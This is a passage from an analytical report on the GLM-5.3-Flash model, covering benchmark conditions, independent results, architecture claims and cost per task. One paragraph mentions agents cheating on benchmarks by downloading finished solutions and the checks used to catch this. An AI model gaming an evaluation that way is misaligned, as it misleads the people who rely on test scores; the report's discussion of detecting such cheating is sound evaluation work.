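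| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Code 2.1.207 | 6 hours | Not given |
| NL2Repo | Not given | Not given | 1 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Not given | Not given | 300,000 |
| Toolathlon Verified (tool use) | Official evaluation service | Not given | Not given |

The footnote for Agents' Last Exam is blank.

A generous time limit helps a slow model. At the 52 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured, GLM-5.3-Flash can write about 1.1 million tokens in six hours but only 187,000 in one. A one-hour limit could therefore lower its score, while a faster model's score might not change. A small context limit similarly hurts any agent that has to remember a long series of steps, unless the harness summarises or removes old material, as Z.ai did for Humanity's Last Exam.

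The choice of grading model can affect scores when answers need interpretation. Z.ai used GPT-5.6 Luna to grade Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that changing the grading model for version 4.1.1 of its index changed most models' scores by less than a point, but one model's by 2.7 points. GLM-5.3-Flash's lead over GLM-5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam is only 0.6 points, so it could depend on which model did the grading.

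Scoring rules can have a much larger effect. Artificial Analysis runs AutomationBench on 657 private tasks and gives partial credit for each objective a model completes, but no credit for a task in which the model breaks a rule. By its figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% this way in September but completed only 41.6% of the tasks in full.

AutomationBench scores from different testers don't belong in one ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Opus 4.8 a score of 48.5% in July, while Z.ai's chart gives it only 41.0. Comparing the Artificial Analysis score with Z.ai's 48.8 for GLM-5.3-Flash would make the two models look nearly tied. Elo ratings can also shift as new models join the comparison. Opus 4.8's GDPval-AA v2 rating was 1,638 in June and 1,582 in Z.ai's August chart.

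Testers must also stop agents from cheating, for example by downloading a finished solution. For NL2Repo, Z.ai used fixed rules and a language model to catch unauthorised downloads. For one test of the larger GLM-5.3, the company removed the benchmark's original checks because they raised false alarms, according to the model card *GLM-5.3*. That may well be reasonable, but it makes the result harder to compare with scores from tests that used those checks.

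The fairest comparisons in Z.ai's chart are GDPval-AA, where Artificial Analysis tested every model, and Toolathlon Verified, where Z.ai got all results from the official service. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 78.4 on Toolathlon, about two points more than Opus 4.8. The comparisons with GLM-5.2 are probably sound, since Z.ai could test both models in the same way. On the other benchmarks, comparisons with other companies' models are weaker evidence, because Z.ai does not say in the footnotes whether it ran those models itself or copied published scores, or which harness and reasoning effort were used.

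### What independent testers found

Artificial Analysis has replaced its index several times since August, so GLM-5.3-Flash's score has fallen from 57 to 28 although the model has not changed. The scores below are comparable only within the same row.

| Date in 2026 | Index version | GLM-5.3-Flash | Other models | Cost per task for GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late August | 4.1.1 | 57 | Claude Opus 5 63, GPT-5.6 Sol 61, GLM-5.3 60, Claude Opus 4.8 57 | $0.09 |
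| September | 4.3 | 42 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra 53, Claude Opus 5 51, GPT-5.6 Sol 47, GPT-5.6 Terra 42 | $0.25 |
| 1 December | 5.0.2 | 28 | GLM-5.3 32, median of similar open-weight models 23 | $0.58 |

These results confirm Z.ai's headline score and the comparison with Opus 4.8. They also show that GLM-5.3-Flash never had the top score. Less than a week after the model's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, nine points higher. Among open-weight models, GLM-5.3-Flash was third in September, behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

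The newer versions of the index also help test whether Z.ai tuned the model to well-known benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40% in version 4.2 to make such tuning harder, and raised it to 45% in version 4.3. A model that owed its score to familiar public tests should have fallen behind. GLM-5.3-Flash's gap with GPT-5.6 Sol only grew from 4 points to 5, while its gap with Claude Opus 5 grew from 6 to 9. The tests also became harder, which could explain the larger change, so there is little sign of serious over-tuning.

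In *Agents on Rails* (2026), Kryukov and Petrov ran a smaller test with one harness for all models. They gave 17 models 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, and let each model try every task three times. They used hidden checks to determine whether each attempt succeeded.

| Model | Successful attempts out of 63 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 | 58 each | 92% |
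| GLM-5.3-Flash | 52 | 83% |
| GLM-5.3 | 50 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50 | 79% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42 | 67% |

GLM-5.3-Flash shared sixth place with Grok 4.6. The margin of error on 63 attempts is at least nine points, so its lead of two attempts over Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 is too small to show that it is better. Its lead of ten over GLM-5.2 is probably real, and supports Z.ai's claim of a large improvement in programming. Kryukov and Petrov had also tested the model before its release, under the name Ox Alpha, and the two results matched. However, they ran every model at its default reasoning effort, which for GLM-5.3-Flash is the maximum. Some rivals may do better at a higher setting.

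According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon later took first place on version 5 of the Intelligence Index on 28 October. Google and Anthropic both released newer models in November. Gemini 4 Neon now leads the private version of AutomationBench with 79.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*. The larger GLM-5.3 scored 62.2% on the same test in September.

The GDPval-AA ranking has changed just as much. GLM-5.3-Flash had the highest rating in Z.ai's August chart, but by late November it was not among the first 15 entries in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which Claude Opus 5.5 led. Several of those entries are the same model at different effort settings, so 15 separate models had not necessarily overtaken it.

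### Whether the architecture caused the gain

In its documentation, Z.ai attributes the model's performance to the combination of its architecture, a richer pre-training corpus and serving infrastructure designed for its chips. The infrastructure can make the model cheaper and faster to run, but it can't improve the answers. Z.ai doesn't list post-training, which probably accounts for much of the improvement over GLM-5.2.

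Most of GLM-5.3-Flash's lead over GLM-5.2 probably appeared after pre-training. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3-Flash's base model beats GLM-4.5's overall and is "competitive" with GLM-5's on most benchmarks, which suggests it is roughly equal to the latter. That is a real achievement with less than half the active parameters. But the finished model beats GLM-5.2, which Z.ai built on the GLM-5 base, by much more: 17 points on DeepSWE and 23 on AutomationBench. More of that lead could have come from pre-training if the base-model tests missed abilities that matter to agents. This is possible because such tests usually ask for short answers and do not involve long tasks with tools.

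The other reason is that GLM-5.3 gained 11 points on Code Bench over GLM-5.2 from post-training alone, since the two have the same network. GLM-5.3-Flash gained about half as much on this test with a new network and a new corpus.

| Model | Network | Pre-training corpus | Post-training | Code Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | GLM-5 design | Older, text | Earlier | 23.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | GLM-5 design | Older, text | Newer | 34.5 |
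| GLM-5.3-Flash | New hybrid, smaller | New, with images and video | Newer | 29.0 |
| Not published | New hybrid, smaller | Older, text | Newer | – |
| Not published | GLM-5 design | New, with images and video | Newer | – |

The two missing models would help to separate the effect of the network from that of the training data. GLM-5.3-Flash differs from GLM-5.3 in architecture, size and data, and possibly in parts of the post-training too. It scores 5.5 points lower on Code Bench and 3 lower on the August index. The hybrid design might have raised quality while the smaller size lowered it, or the new data might have made up for a loss from the design.

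Raschka points out that a difference in Intelligence Index scores cannot identify the design choice behind it, because training data, post-training, tools, reasoning settings and the amount of computation used for each answer could also affect the score. Extra computation from longer reasoning does not explain why GLM-5.3-Flash comes so close to GLM-5.3, since the smaller model wrote 124 million tokens on version 5 of the index and GLM-5.3 wrote 135 million.

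The evidence fits a more modest claim, that the new architecture lets a model do about as well with much less computation. This only requires the architecture to reduce the work for each token without lowering scores by much. The reduction in work follows directly from the published dimensions.

### What an ablation would have to hold fixed

An ablation trains two models that differ in one part and compares the results. To test GLM-5.3-Flash's attention design, Z.ai would have to keep these things the same:

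- the number of stored and active parameters
- the training text, images and video, and the order in which the model processes them
- the amount of post-training, or none at all
- the reasoning effort, harness and limits in the final tests.

The training settings need more care, because a learning rate that suits one design may be too high for another. The fairest method is to tune the rate separately for each design, with equal effort.

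It's also hard to change only one part of this model. A comparison model with sparse attention in every layer would need position encoding, because it would have no KDA layers to supply word order. IndexPool is easier to isolate, because Z.ai could train the same network with an indexer key for every token. Z.ai could also easily replace the hyper-connections with ordinary residual connections.

Such tests don't require a full-size model. Z.ai tested the repeated layers of GLM-5.4 at 30 billion parameters, and Moonshot tested KDA at 48 billion. Tests on small models can't establish what happens at 320 billion, but testing three or four sizes would show whether an advantage grows or shrinks with scale. The comparison should include both short and long texts, because the hybrid's savings and its most likely weaknesses appear in long ones.

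### What a task costs

GLM-5.3-Flash's list price is $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis reports an 80% discount on cached input. The $0.045 per task in Z.ai's announcement includes a 50% launch discount that ended on 9 September, two weeks after the release. At the list price, the same tasks cost $0.09 each.

Z.ai's claim that this level of performance used to cost about ten times as much holds up even without the discount. Opus 4.8 cost $1.78 per task in June, about 20 times GLM-5.3-Flash's undiscounted cost. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Kimi K3 scored within three points of the leading model in July at $0.94 per task, about ten times GLM-5.3-Flash's undiscounted cost.

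The model card's claim that GLM-5.3-Flash beats GLM-5.2 at "one-tenth the price" needs more caution. GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 per task in July, only about 3.6 times as much as GLM-5.3-Flash. The card probably refers to the price per token. A model with one-tenth the price per token saves less than 90% on a whole task if it uses more tokens or gets fewer of them from the cache.

GLM-5.3-Flash's list price is unchanged, but its cost per task has since risen to $0.58 because the newer index contains longer and harder tasks. GLM-5.3 costs $5.01 per task on the same index, according to *GLM-5.3*, or 8.6 times as much. Its token prices, $1.40 and $4.40, are about nine times as high, which accounts for almost the whole difference.

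Cost per success is a better measure than cost per attempt, because failed attempts cost money too. In the Rails test, GLM-5.3-Flash cost $3.31 for all 63 attempts, or about 6 cents for each success. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $75, or $1.29 for each success. The cheaper model is the better buy if a program can check the results automatically and try again after a failure. If an engineer has to find each mistake, a few minutes of their time cost more than the difference in price per success. The test took place during the launch discount, so the same attempts may cost more now.

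GLM-5.3-Flash costs more to use than DeepSeek V4-Flash, a similar model. Eden AI estimates that 1,000 small agent tasks, each with 10,000 input and 3,000 output tokens, would cost $2.38 with GLM-5.3-Flash and $2.24 with DeepSeek. But Eden AI assumes that half of GLM-5.3-Flash's input comes from the cache and none of DeepSeek's does. Without the cache, GLM-5.3-Flash would cost $3.00, a third more than DeepSeek.

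### Why a low price does not show low computing cost

A company may price a model below what it costs to run to win customers, or well above that cost while it has no close competitor. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. The cost of running the model probably did not fall by 80% on the same day.

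Z.ai's own prices don't follow computation closely either. Its coding subscription charges half as many points at night and at weekends, when the chips would otherwise be less busy, although each token needs the same arithmetic at any hour. GLM-5.4 needs about a third more arithmetic per token than GLM-5.3, yet Z.ai launched its API at the previous model's price.

The same caution applies to the ninefold price gap between GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. By the earlier estimates, GLM-5.3 needs roughly three to five times as many operations per token, depending on context length. Its much larger KV cache can explain some of the remaining gap, because fewer users fit on each chip. Z.ai's profit margins may explain the rest, but the company has not published what either model costs to run.

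Other companies' prices are better evidence, since a company that only hosts the model has less reason to sell it at a loss for long. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de GLM-5.3-Flash* counted 26 providers in November. If several of them keep charging about as little as Z.ai while renting hardware at market rates, the computing cost is probably below that price. It would be better still to measure directly how many tokens per second a chip of known price produces, at a stated context length and with a stated share of the input from the cache.
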